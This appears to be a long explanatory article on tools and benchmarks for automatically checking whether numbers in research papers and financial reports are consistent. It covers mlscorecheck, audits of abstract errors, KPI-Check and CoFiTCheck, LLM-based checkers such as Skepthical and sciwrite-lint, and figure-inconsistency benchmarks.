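The Python package *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) extends this kind of check to many other scores. The user enters the printed scores, the rounding uncertainty and a description of the experiment, including the class sizes and any averaging. The package then determines whether that experiment could have produced those scores.

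For a single test set, every supported score depends on two unknown whole numbers: the true positives (positive images the classifier got right) and the true negatives (negative images it got right). The package goes through the possible values of one number and calculates which range of the other would fit each score, which is faster than trying every pair when the test set is large. If the ranges for all the scores share a whole number for at least one of those values, the scores are consistent. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) explains that this keeps the test, which covers 20 common scores, practical for millions of items.

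The package can allow for authors who always round up or always round down, so a printed 0.90 could stand for anything from 0.89 to 0.91. In the invented paper, the sensitivity still allows only 45 true positives, and the specificity allows 119 to 121 true negatives. But the accuracy requires 170 to 174 correct images in total, and therefore 125 to 129 true negatives. The two ranges for true negatives don't overlap, so the package would report an inconsistency.

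More decimals make the test much stricter. One example in the package, based on a public set of skin images, has an accuracy of 0.7916, a sensitivity of 0.2933 and a specificity of 0.9145. These scores are consistent, but changing the accuracy to 0.7926 makes them impossible.

Averages over folds need a different method because each fold has its own true positives and true negatives. Even five small folds, with ten positive and ten negative items each, allow about 10 billion combinations. The package therefore turns each printed score into a condition. For an average accuracy *a* over *k* folds, with rounding uncertainty ε, the condition is

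$$a - \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{tp_i + tn_i}{p_i + n_i} \;\le\; a + \varepsilon$$

where fold *i* contains *p<sub>i</sub>* positive and *n<sub>i</sub>* negative items, of which the classifier got *tp<sub>i</sub>* and *tn<sub>i</sub>* right. The unknowns appear only in sums with fixed weights, so the conditions are linear. An integer linear programming solver can then either find whole numbers that meet all the conditions or establish that there are none. The method works only for the four supported scores that are linear in this sense: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the plain average of the last two, called balanced accuracy.

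The solver also needs the class counts in each fold, which papers seldom report. If every fold has nearly the same mix of classes, the package can work out the counts. Otherwise it has to try every way of dividing the classes among the folds. There are 673 ways to divide 30 positive and 300 negative items among five folds, which is manageable, but the number grows quickly for larger or more balanced datasets.

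### What the tests found in medical machine learning

The largest application is to programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Researchers compare these programs on the same 20 test images, known as DRIVE. The retina fills a disc in the middle of each image, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside it. Those pixels are easy to classify as "not a vessel". A program that classifies 94% of the pixels inside the disc correctly would score 95.8% if the score also included the pixels outside and the program got all of those right.

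Many papers don't state which pixels they counted. Fazekas and Kovács summarise an earlier study in which they tested the scores from 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the others fitted only one, which revealed how it had been calculated. Most of the papers ranked programs by scores that were not comparable. Few readers could have noticed this from a single paper, since a correct score can still mislead when another paper compares it with scores calculated differently.

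A second application involves predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The standard dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative records, and several teams reported almost perfect predictions. A group that included Kovács reimplemented the methods of 11 papers and could not reproduce their results. The most likely cause was oversampling, which adds artificial records that resemble the real ones in the smaller class. Oversampling is legitimate within the training data, but if researchers do it before dividing the data into folds, records that closely resemble the test records end up in the training data and inflate the scores.

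Fazekas and Kovács showed for one of the 11 papers that the printed scores alone point to this mistake. The paper reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%, averaged over five folds. None of the 918 ways to divide the original records into five folds can produce these scores. The paper mentioned using oversampling to raise the number of positive records to 244. When Fazekas and Kovács assumed that the artificial records were also in the test folds, they found a division that could produce the scores.

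That match is weak evidence by itself. There were 2.6 million possible divisions, and the one the program found has one fold with a single positive record and another with a single negative record, which a random split would hardly ever produce. The weighted average is more convincing. The printed sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 96.6% if 38 records are positive and 262 are negative, but if 244 are positive they imply 94.47%, exactly the figure in the paper.

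The third application covered the ten most-cited papers in a survey of skin-lesion classification. Seven reported enough detail to be tested. Of the 139 sets of scores in those seven papers, 30 were inconsistent, but 24 of the 30 came from two papers. Fazekas and Kovács suggested that typing errors might explain the scattered cases in three other papers.

In one of the two papers, all 20 sets failed. Some accuracies were higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Fazekas and Kovács tried several explanations, including swapped columns and a different choice of classes, but none accounted for the failures. In the other paper, four of eight sets failed because its authors had calculated each score twice, treating each class in turn as the positive one, and then taken an average weighted by class size. The paper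 mentions this method, and the scores are consistent with it, but Fazekas and Kovács still count them as inconsistent with the usual definitions. Their objection is fair if other researchers copy the numbers into a comparison table, but the paper's authors had not made an arithmetical mistake.

### How certain a failed test is

Fazekas and Kovács describe their test as free of false positives because it relies on exact arithmetic rather than probabilities. This is true of what the program checks, which is whether a particular experiment could have produced the scores. They acknowledge that a failure may mean the assumed experiment is wrong. The user has to enter the experiment, often from an incomplete description, so false alarms are still possible in practice.

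Undisclosed exclusions are one source of inconsistencies. Suppose the evaluation in the invented paper had left out 115 of the 150 negative images because the files were damaged. If the classifier got 28 of the other 35 right, its specificity would still be 0.80, and its accuracy would be 73/85, or 86%. All three scores would be correct, but the description of the test set would be wrong.

Unusual averaging is another possible explanation, but a limited one. Averaging over several runs on the same 200 images would not produce 86%, because every run has the same 50 positive and 150 negative images, so the average accuracy would still be 82.5%. Balanced accuracy would be 85%, which doesn't match either. Averaging over folds could explain the 86% only if the mix of classes differed a lot between folds.

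According to Kovács and Fazekas, the older program DConfusion ignores averaging over folds and does not fully account for rounding, so it may flag correct scores. Some of the errors that Shepperd and colleagues counted with DConfusion could therefore be false alarms.

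## Comparing numbers across the abstract, text and tables

GRIM and mlscorecheck start from numbers that a person has already found in the paper. To check an abstract against the rest of a paper, a program has to find the numbers itself and work out which ones to compare, because any sentence, table cell or caption could repeat or contradict any other.

### The procedure

The work has five steps:

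1. Convert the document to text, keeping each table cell attached to its row and column headings.
2. Extract each number with its unit and a description of what it measures, including the group and the condition.
3. Decide which numbers describe the same quantity, and which should add up to another number.
4. Compare them, allowing for rounding.
5. Report each mismatch with both passages, so that a person can read them side by side.

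The comparison itself is mostly simple. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (Hillebrand, Deußer and colleagues, 2022) shows a German company report whose text gives the value of some shares as EUR 73.8 million, while the balance sheet has 73.800.962,67, in German notation. To match the two values, a program has to read the full stops as thousands separators, convert to millions and round to one decimal place. It should round only once. If a table has 84.46% and the abstract gives 85%, the abstract is wrong, although the author may have got there by rounding to 84.5 first.

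Matching the numbers is much harder. In the invented paper, 60 annotators took part according to the abstract, but the methods section lists groups of 30 and 28. The number 58 doesn't appear anywhere, so a program that only looks for repeated numbers has nothing to compare with the 60. To find the mismatch, a program has to work out that these are the only two groups, that nobody belongs to both, and that the group sizes should add up to the number who "took part".

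The abstract's figure of 60 may still be correct. The 56 degrees of freedom confirm that the analysis used 58 people, but 60 may have started the study and two may have left before the end. The check can show only that the paper doesn't account for two people.

### Disagreements that are not errors

Dropouts also change percentages. Suppose 45 annotators said they would do the task again. That is 75% of the 60 who started but 78% of the 58 who finished, and a paper could correctly report both figures. A checker therefore needs the denominator of each percentage as well as its label.

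Another common source of false alarms is the difference between absolute and relative change. If a classifier's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, it has gained 8 percentage points, or 11.4% of its earlier value (8/70). An abstract may give one figure and a table the other. A checker can avoid this false alarm by calculating both before it flags a mismatch.

Rounded percentages often don't add up to 100. Rounding to a whole number can change each percentage by up to half a point, so the sum of *k* percentages can be off by up to *k*/2 points. For example, if 200 people fall into six categories, five with 33 people and one with 35, the exact shares are 16.5% five times and 17.5% once. Rounding halves up turns these into 17% five times and 18% once, which add up to 103%. With one decimal place, the sum can be off by at most *k*/20 points.

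If two percentages should total 100, rounding each to a whole number can put their sum off by at most one point. Rounding therefore can't explain one of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues inserted into an astrophysics paper, where 40% of the possible models were inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" were acceptable. But if people can choose several answers to a question, the percentages may correctly add up to far more than 100.

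### What people found by hand

The usual baseline for such checks is *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles*, a 1999 audit of six medical journals by Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister. For each abstract, one of three examiners checked every item against the article's text, tables and figures, and called the abstract deficient if any item differed from the body or was missing from it. The examiners accepted rounding only if the abstract gave the rounded value and the body gave the more exact one. A second examiner reread 42 of the articles and reached the same verdict on 38.

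Of the 264 abstracts, 104 (39%) were deficient. In 75 of them (28% of the total), at least one item contradicted the body. The other 29 were deficient only because they contained information missing from the body. Many of the discrepancies were minor. For example, one abstract reported "42 consecutive patients" when there had been 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Others were more serious. One abstract gave 15-year survival as 48%, but the body gave 58%.

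An earlier randomised trial by Pitkin and Branagan found that giving authors specific instructions about abstract accuracy did not prevent these errors. Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journal staff would have to verify every item themselves. Few journals can take on that much work, which is a good argument for automating it.

Later audits show that the rate depends on the field and the definition. The review by Li and colleagues includes a study of 400 articles in eight psychology journals, which used almost the same definition as the 1999 audit and found 13% of abstracts deficient. The review's overall median happens to equal the 1999 figure, but it is a poor estimate of how often numbers disagree within a paper, because most of its studies examined conference abstracts and one of the others counted misleadingly favourable conclusions instead of mismatched data. The review's median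 of 19% for major inconsistencies is based on four studies, all of conference abstracts.

Abstracts may be more reliable on a study's main points. In *How well do structured abstracts reflect the articles they summarize?*, Peacock, Peters and Peacock checked 20 abstracts of randomised trials and found that 19 correctly stated the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure.

No one seems to have repeated these audits with automated tools. The closest work is *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, which used language models to compare the outcomes researchers registered before a trial with those they later posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The method detected 97% of changes, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. It cost an estimated $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. Finding matching numbers in the running text of a paper is probably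 harder, because this method compares two records that each list outcomes.

### Cross-checking company accounts

Outside research, the most developed programs of this kind check financial reports. Several people write and update each report, and auditors spend a long time comparing its numbers by hand.

Hillebrand and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS, the University of Bonn and the auditing firm PwC, built KPI-Check, a program that links figures in the text of German annual reports to lines in the balance sheet and the profit and loss statement. One language model finds the name of each figure in a sentence, such as "revenue", and its value. Another discards combinations of sentences and tables that are unlikely to share a figure. A third then matches the remaining names that mean the same thing.

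KPI-Check compares values only after matching their names. It hides the values from the matching models, which would otherwise learn to pair equal numbers and miss pairs in which one number is wrong.

An average report contained about eight true pairs and 2,900 unrelated ones. KPI-Check found 73% of the true pairs, and 73% of the pairs it proposed were correct. These percentages measure matching, not the detection of errors. Labelling 7,548 reports by hand would have taken too long, so Hillebrand and colleagues labelled most pairs by whether their values agreed after rounding. A pair containing an error therefore counted as unrelated, and KPI-Check's score fell if it found the pair. They show three such cases, in which KPI-Check correctly linked figures with mismatched rounding or units. They assume that such errors are rare, so the effect on the overall score is probably small.

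*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* compares the numbers in every table of a document with those in every other table. Its program, CoFiTCheck, reads Chinese share prospectuses, auditor's reports and annual reports, which contain 4,500 to 8,800 numbers on average. The auditor's reports contain about 73,000 unrelated pairs of numbers for every related pair.

To handle so many pairs, CoFiTCheck first uses a small language model to turn the context of each number into an embedding, a list of coordinates that are close together for numbers with similar meanings. It keeps only the pairs whose two embeddings are close. A larger model then uses the tables around each remaining pair, with all the values masked, to determine whether the two numbers describe the same fact. The whole process takes 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards, compared with almost 13 days without the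 first stage.

CoFiTCheck's matching has a precision of 87% to 93% and a recall of 87% to 92%, depending on the type of document. Even at these rates, it could produce many false alarms. An auditor's report contains about 1,130 true pairs. The program would propose about as many, and about 150 of those would be wrong. Numbers that describe different things usually have different values, so most of the wrong pairs would look like errors in the report, while a carefully prepared report might contain only a few real errors.

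An imperfect program can still save auditors time, because checking one document by hand usually takes tens of hours. An earlier program, AutoCheck, matched numbers less accurately than CoFiTCheck but reduced auditors' working hours by 52% to 68%.

Totals are easier to check because the layout of a table often shows which numbers belong together. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) recalculated the totals in tables of company accounts. In a random sample of 597 financial statements, 47,982 checks passed exactly, 63 passed within rounding and 67 failed, few enough for a person to review. The 99.9% pass rate excludes another 19,668 checks, 29% of the total, that did not run.

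### Skepthical: language models extract, code calculates

Research papers are less uniform than company accounts, so recent checkers use general-purpose language models to find the numbers. Zubeldia and colleagues built one such checker, Skepthical, an AI reviewer with separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues.

In the numbers module, two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, read the PDF independently. Each lists numerical statements to check and assigns every statement to one of eleven kinds:

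- a number in the abstract that should agree with the body, a constant that recurs through the paper, or two whole numbers that should be equal
- the total of a table row, the total of a table column, or another sum with a stated total
- percentages that should add up to 100, or a percentage of a stated quantity
- a ratio, a difference or a rounded value

For every statement, each model must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper that include the number, and copy the number exactly as printed. A script then keeps only the statements for which both models gave the same passage, number and kind of check. A third model, GPT-4.1, is given the passage without the extractors' answer and has to identify the number. The module accepts the statement only if all three models agree.

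Ordinary Python code handles the remaining steps. Each of the eleven kinds has a fixed function that does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total. A fixed rule sets the severity of each mismatch.

These precautions protect better against misread or invented numbers than against numbers that are wrongly matched. If both extractors matched the 60 annotators in the abstract with the 58 in the methods as values that had to be equal, the code would correctly find a difference of two, but the flag could be a false alarm because two people might have dropped out.

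Requiring agreement also reduces coverage, since the module sets aside any statement that only one extractor lists. GPT-5.5 therefore reads the whole paper once more, looking for quantities whose values differ between distant parts and for errors that both extractors missed. The module discards any of these findings whose quotation doesn't occur in the paper, and marks the rest as not verified by code.

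Most of the numbers module's misses happen because it does not select the relevant statements to check. In a test on astrophysics papers, Skepthical as a whole found 36 of 45 injected numerical errors, and the numbers module identified 27 of those 36. According to an analysis that Zubeldia and colleagues ran with Claude, the module had never selected the statements it missed, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

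### sciwrite-lint: a small model on the author's computer

Samsonau designed sciwrite-lint for authors who don't want to send an unpublished manuscript to an AI company. It runs on the author's own computer and uses Qwen3 8B, a freely downloadable language model that fits on a consumer graphics card. The program runs 23 checks in a fixed order, and the model never chooses what to look up or which tool to use.

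Three of the checks use fixed rules on the manuscript alone. They find citations with no entry in the bibliography, cross-references that lead nowhere, and figures that the text never mentions. The language model handles the numerical checks, looking for:

- numbers in the text that contradict a table
- percentages that don't add up to 100
- sample sizes that change between sections without explanation
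- totals that don't match their parts
- factual claims in the abstract that the body contradicts
- statistical results that contradict their description in words

The condition "without explanation" suits cases like the missing annotators, because the model can accept 60 and 58 if the paper mentions that two people dropped out. The disadvantage is that sciwrite-lint also uses the language model to add numbers, whereas Skepthical uses code.

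Samsonau tested the program on 30 papers it had not processed before and reports a recall of 98.5% on 68 injected errors. All 68 were invented citations or broken cross-references, which the fixed rules are designed to find, and none were numerical errors.

The evaluation of false alarms also provides little evidence about the numerical checks, so their accuracy on real papers remains unknown. On the 27 papers it finished, sciwrite-lint raised 1,755 findings, 1,592 of them about the existence or details of references. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, judged 379 of the most prominent findings and rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Samsonau attributes most of the false ones to a crude search for references by title, which has since been replaced.

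Samsonau also suggests that small models may be better suited to verification, because a model with strong priors could wrongly reject a surprising result. This argument is more plausible for judging scientific claims than for comparing a number in the text with a table, where priors about the field should matter less.

### One long prompt or a pipeline

A simpler design gives a single model the whole paper and a long list of instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues combined Skepthical's instructions into a prompt of almost 6,000 words and tried it on three models without tools. They also gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs. The costs and times below are for complete reviews of astrophysics papers, including checks of citations and mathematics, so checking the numbers alone would be cheaper.

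| Set-up | How it does the arithmetic | Cost per paper | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt, average of three models | Inside the model | $0.55 | about 2 minutes |
| Claude Code with the same instructions | Inside the model, or in Python if the agent writes a script | $1.73 | about 9 minutes |
| Skepthical | In Python for every accepted statement | $2.41 | about 24 minutes |

Skepthical cost more than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt but found about the same share of the injected numerical errors. The pipeline's advantage is that people can audit its results. When code has verified a flag, a reader can find the quoted passage, confirm the number and repeat the calculation. A single model may also quote the passage, but the reader can't see how it reached its verdict.

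The pipeline is also easier to repeat because Python always gives the same result for the same numbers. However, the extractors are language models and may choose different statements on another run. Companies also withdraw old models, and then nobody can reproduce the original check exactly. Samsonau chose a fixed, downloadable model partly to avoid this problem.

A model that can run code will not necessarily do so. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts when given the long instructions, but none when given a one-sentence request for a referee report.

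Code and models also catch different problems. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared a program that traced reported numbers to their sources with a language model that audited the reports. The program flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of 25 fabricated ones whose numbers were consistent. The model flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its flags rested on a sound finding. In Dong's tests that used both methods, the code never flagged a correct item, while the model sometimes made mistakes. A person therefore needs to check a model's flags more closely than those from code, and Skepthical makes this easier by labelling the two separately.

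## Checking figures against the text

FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) describes two bar charts whose bar heights didn't match their labels, both shown in the livestream where OpenAI introduced its model GPT-5 in August 2025. In one chart, the bar for 69.1% was as tall as the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than either. In the other, which covered deception by the models, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the errors a "mega chart screwup", and the company corrected the charts in its blog post, according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*.

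A program that compared each bar with its label would have flagged both charts, but it couldn't have told whether the bar or the label was wrong. In the deception chart, the label was wrong and the short bar was closer to the correct rate. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's rate from 50% to 16.5%.

### What a figure check involves

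In the GPT-5 charts, the two things to compare were next to each other. More often, the claim about a figure is in its caption or several pages away. A checker then has to read values, labels or trends from the image, find the sentence or table that makes a claim about them, and decide whether the two agree.

Suppose the invented paper had a bar chart of the annotators' mean confidence, with a 350-pixel axis running from 0 to 7. Each pixel would represent 0.02 points. A 260-pixel bar would represent 5.20, which agrees with the 5.19 in the text, but the checker should flag a 230-pixel bar, which would represent 4.60. Readings this coarse can reveal a wrong bar, but they can't replace GRIM, which depends on the second decimal.

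Many contradictions don't involve values. A legend may swap two methods, or a caption may describe a falling curve as rising. Ordinary code can't easily detect these errors, so researchers have mostly tested language models that accept images.

### Tests that supply the figure

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had flagged in 353 papers submitted to ICLR for 2024 and 2025. Authors who reply to their reviewers usually fix such errors, so the team used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied. A language model searched 18,009 reviews and picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies. Human annotators then checked the reviewers' remarks against the papers and kept only those that described a real, identifiable inconsistency. The most common kinds were contradictions within one figure (24%) and between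 a figure and the text (22%). Reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency in 17% of the submissions for 2025.

The benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model has to say what the inconsistency is, choose a way to fix it, or pick the figure or table that conflicts with a given one. Selch and colleagues tested 21 models, whose average scores ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%. These are the results of the best two:

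| Task | What the model saw | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the inconsistency | Relevant excerpts | 63.8% | 65.9% |
| Identify the inconsistency | Relevant pages | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| Identify the inconsistency | Whole paper | 46.9% | 39.8% |
| Choose a fix | Relevant excerpts | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Choose a fix | Whole paper | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Find the conflicting figure or table | One figure or table | 70.3% | 66.7% |

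Scores fell as the models received more of the paper. Poor legibility may explain part of the drop, because Selch and colleagues fitted each whole paper into five images with many pages on each.

The wording of the answers also affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 57.6% of the inconsistencies without seeing any of the papers, apparently from the style and length of the options. Selch and colleagues therefore rewrote the options in a uniform structured format, which cut this to 34.0%. The scores in the table use that format. Eight experienced researchers each answered ten questions with the options in ordinary language, and got 77.5% right with excerpts and 65.0% with the whole paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with the same wording, but it also got 70% right without the paper, compared with 27.5% for the researchers.

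Letting a model reason before it answers greatly improves its score. InternVL3.5 38B scored 54.4% across all the excerpts with reasoning and 40.4% without. One chart counts successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and some of its error bars extend below zero, which is impossible for a count. The model found this error when it reasoned, but without reasoning it complained about overlapping axis labels that were legible.

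Every question in PRISMM-Bench indicates to the model that something is wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *THEMIS*, also included the possibility that figure and text agree. They took figures from 150 biomedical papers and altered the captions or related sentences. In 60 cases they changed one to three numbers, and in 90 they replaced trend words such as "increase" with their opposites. They avoided numbers and words printed in the image, so a model couldn't find the error just by matching text. To detect a numerical mismatch, it had to estimate values from the picture, while for a trend mismatch it only had to identify the direction of a change.

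The models had to decide whether the text contained a numerical mismatch, a trend mismatch or neither. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best with 66.3%, and GPT-5 scored 60.7%. But half of the 300 questions appear to use unaltered text, in which case a model that always answered "consistent" would score 50%. The models were worse at pointing out the altered sentences, with a best score of 37 on a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct passage. The main results combine the two kinds of mismatch, so they don't show which is harder to detect.

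### Finding the flawed figure in a whole paper

A reviewer doesn't know in advance which figure to check. Zhang and colleagues tested six models under this condition, using 31 complete manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench that each had one documented error involving a figure. They gave the models the page images and asked for a thorough, critical peer review without mentioning the error. The models reviewed each manuscript several times, sometimes with a border drawn around the flawed figure or an unrelated one, but the borders made no clear difference.

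Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but two grading models accepted only 47 (3.3%) as diagnosing the contradiction. Another 23.2% raised some concern about the figure without an accepted diagnosis. A mention is weak evidence that the reviewing model noticed a problem, because in manuscripts with a comparable figure or table nearby, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time and its neighbour 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

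Zhang and colleagues then ran a second experiment to find out what would help. Each row below covers 186 reviews, one by each model of each manuscript:

| What the model received | Accepted diagnoses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and request for a review | 4.3% | 1.1–8.1% |
| The same, plus an instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% | 2.7–12.4% |
| The same as the first row, plus the name of the flawed figure | 20.4% | 13.4–28.5% |
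| Name of the flawed figure and a question about its consistency | 17.2% | 10.2–25.3% |
| Three figures that the model had chosen itself, with the same question | 4.8% | 1.6–8.6% |
| Text of the paper without its images | 2.2% | 0.0–4.8% |

Naming the figure in the prompt helped most, even though the prompt didn't say anything was wrong with it. Telling the model to check every figure and table against its caption and the rest of the paper, which is probably what many users would write, made no clear difference. The data don't rule out a modest benefit from this general instruction, but any benefit was much smaller than the gain from naming the figure.

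Even when the prompt named the flawed figure, about four in five reviews missed the contradiction. Many of them criticised the right figure for the wrong reason. For 14 manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues also put an image of the figure next to the conflicting text. The graders accepted 15.5% of those answers, compared with 22.6% for the same manuscripts when the prompt only named the figure. With so few manuscripts, the difference could easily be chance, but the contradictions were still hard to recognise when both sides were shown together.

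In 20 manuscripts, the evidence of the error was only in the drawing, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. None of the 120 text-only reviews of these manuscripts contained an accepted diagnosis, compared with 15.8% of reviews when the figure was named and the page images were supplied.

When the models chose which figures and tables to check, they ranked them by how central they were to the paper's claims and checked the top three. The flawed figure was among the three in only 34% of runs. A central figure isn't necessarily wrong, and authors may check their main figures more carefully. Ranking by likelihood of error might work better, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

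### Lenient grading and older models

The rates of accepted diagnoses are probably too high. Two of the researchers read 100 reviews from the first experiment without knowing how the models had graded them. Of the 19 accepted reviews on which they could reach a verdict, both researchers confirmed only ten. They did not jointly confirm any review that the models had rejected. If the same share held for all 47 accepted reviews, the true rate would be below 2%, although 19 reviews are too few for an exact correction.

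Nobody audited the second experiment this way. Its comparisons are sound only if the graders were equally lenient in every condition, and they may not have been. Graders could more easily mistake a review for a correct diagnosis when it concentrates on the right figure, which would exaggerate the benefit of naming the figure. The gain from 4.3% to 20.4% is large enough that some benefit probably remains.

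Some of the documented errors are also debatable. In 18 of the 31 manuscripts, the figure conflicts with what an expert would expect rather than with an explicit statement in the paper. Ten of the 47 accepted diagnoses concern a manuscript in which a table and a figure measure different things, so their different rankings may not be contradictory.

The results also depend heavily on the model. The six reviewers were GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews in the first experiment. In the second, naming the figure raised its rate from 16% to 45%, while GPT-5 nano stayed at zero. The study doesn't measure the best performance available when Zhang and colleagues ran it in November 2026, because they used the stronger models GPT-6 Astra, Claude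 Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon only to grade or audit reviews. They also ran the three OpenAI reviewers at a low reasoning setting, which probably hurt their performance, given how much reasoning helped on PRISMM-Bench.

### Checking every figure separately

For someone who wants to check a paper's figures, these results favour a list over a general request for a review. The procedure would be:

1. List every figure in the paper.
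2. For each one, collect the caption, the sentences that cite it and any table that reports the same data.
3. Give the model the image and these claims, and ask whether they agree.
4. Repeat this in a separate request for the next figure.

Checking each figure in a separate request removes the need to guess which figure is wrong. It costs more than a single review, because a paper with ten figures needs ten requests.

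Zhang and colleagues did not test this procedure. They named only the flawed figure, and they mention checking each candidate separately as a next step. Their data hint that separate checks work better. In 64 runs, the model's three chosen figures included the flawed one, and checking all three together led to four accepted diagnoses. When the same models were given only the flawed figure's name and the same question for the same manuscripts, they produced 13 accepted diagnoses. However, this comparison was unplanned, and the results were not clearly different when the figure was named without the question.

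False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. When the prompt named the flawed figure, a separate panel of models judged that 44% of reviews asserted some contradiction, but the graders accepted only 20% as having found the documented one. At least 24% therefore asserted a different one, and the human audit of the first experiment suggests that few such claims are correct. If sound figures attracted unfounded claims at the same rate, checking a paper with nine sound figures and one flawed one would produce about two false alarms on the sound figures and find the real error only one time in five. The study didn't measure false alarms on sound figures, and stronger models may do much better.

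A person therefore has to check each flag. This is quicker if the model has to quote the claim, name the part of the figure that conflicts with it, and state the value or direction it read there. The person can then compare one sentence with one part of one image.

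## Measuring how well language models find errors

Researchers test checkers on papers with either injected or documented errors, and both kinds can distort the results.

### Injected and documented errors

Researchers who insert errors into a document themselves know what and where those errors are, and can insert as many as they need and choose how obvious to make them.

Errors that researchers insert into a paper to test a model may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually change a number in one place and leave the correct value everywhere else. An author who miscalculates may copy the wrong value into the abstract, the table and the conclusion, so the paper has no inconsistency to find.

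Other injected errors may be impossible to find. In one example from Zubeldia and colleagues, a language model changed a count of 47,279 galaxies in a table to 47,269. The abstract gives the whole sample as about 290,000, so the changed count doesn't contradict it. Unless the paper prints an exact total, no checker could catch this error, and counting it as a miss makes recall look too low.

Documented errors are real mistakes, but few are usable. According to *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), this is because retraction notes often don't specify the error and critics on PubPeer sometimes misunderstand the paper. Someone therefore has to confirm each error by hand.

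The papers may also contain errors that nobody recorded. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports a search for counterexamples to claims in 793 mathematics preprints. Of the 656 that appeared before August 2026, about 30% had an error that was simple to fix, and another 6% had a central claim that needed reworking.

A test that accepts only recorded errors counts correct flags for unrecorded errors as false alarms. Suppose a paper has five errors, but a reviewer recorded only one. A checker that flags all five and raises one false alarm has a precision of 5/6, or 83%. Such a test would measure its precision as 1/6, or 17%.

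### The first benchmarks

SPOT, which Son and colleagues published in May 2025, contained 91 documented errors in 83 papers, taken from withdrawn preprints and PubPeer discussions. The best of the early 2025 models tested had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so it missed most of the documented errors. Its true precision is probably higher, because some of the errors it reported may have been real but undocumented. Undocumented errors don't affect the recall.

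Xi and colleagues used injected errors in FLAWS to build a larger test. They chose papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025, hoping these would contain few serious mistakes of their own. Two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote passages to undermine a key claim, and a filter removed trivial changes. This produced 713 altered papers.

Five models then ranked the passages they considered most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the injected error among its first three passages in 19.2% of papers and among its first ten in 39.1%.

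PaperAudit-Bench, from January 2026, also injects errors into machine-learning papers. It comes with a detector built on Qwen3 14B, a small, freely downloadable model. Zubeldia and colleagues later ran this detector on their own injected errors, and it found fewer than 3% of them.

### The Skepthical benchmark

Zubeldia and colleagues published a more detailed test and their AI reviewer, Skepthical, in November 2026. They used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. Every model's training data ended before those dates, so none could have memorised the papers.

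Each paper has a clean copy and three altered ones. Each altered copy contains four errors, one of each type: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a "general" error, which can be anything from a typo to a contradiction between abstract and body. Across the three copies, each type appears once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form, making 12 errors per paper. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total is 357 instead of 360.

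These are three of the numerical errors:

- **Subtle:** the abstract gives the upper end of a range as 0.35, while the body still has 0.34.
- **Clear:** a method is 200 times faster and cuts a calculation from 13 hours to 6 minutes, which would be only 130 times faster. The original said 4 minutes.
- **Blatant:** the abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, but the paper analyses 14.

Three language models compared each review with the list of injected errors and decided by majority vote which errors the review had found. In uncertain cases, one of the three judged again using the full text of the paper. To test these decisions, a researcher judged all the reviews of one paper without seeing the models' decisions, and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models counted an error as found and the researcher did not, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

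The table gives the share of injected errors that each of the twelve systems found. The short prompt is a one-sentence request for a referee report. The long prompt contains Skepthical's instructions, which are almost 6,000 words long.

| System | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80% | 80% | 60% | 64% |
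| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 56% | 56% | 37% | 44% |
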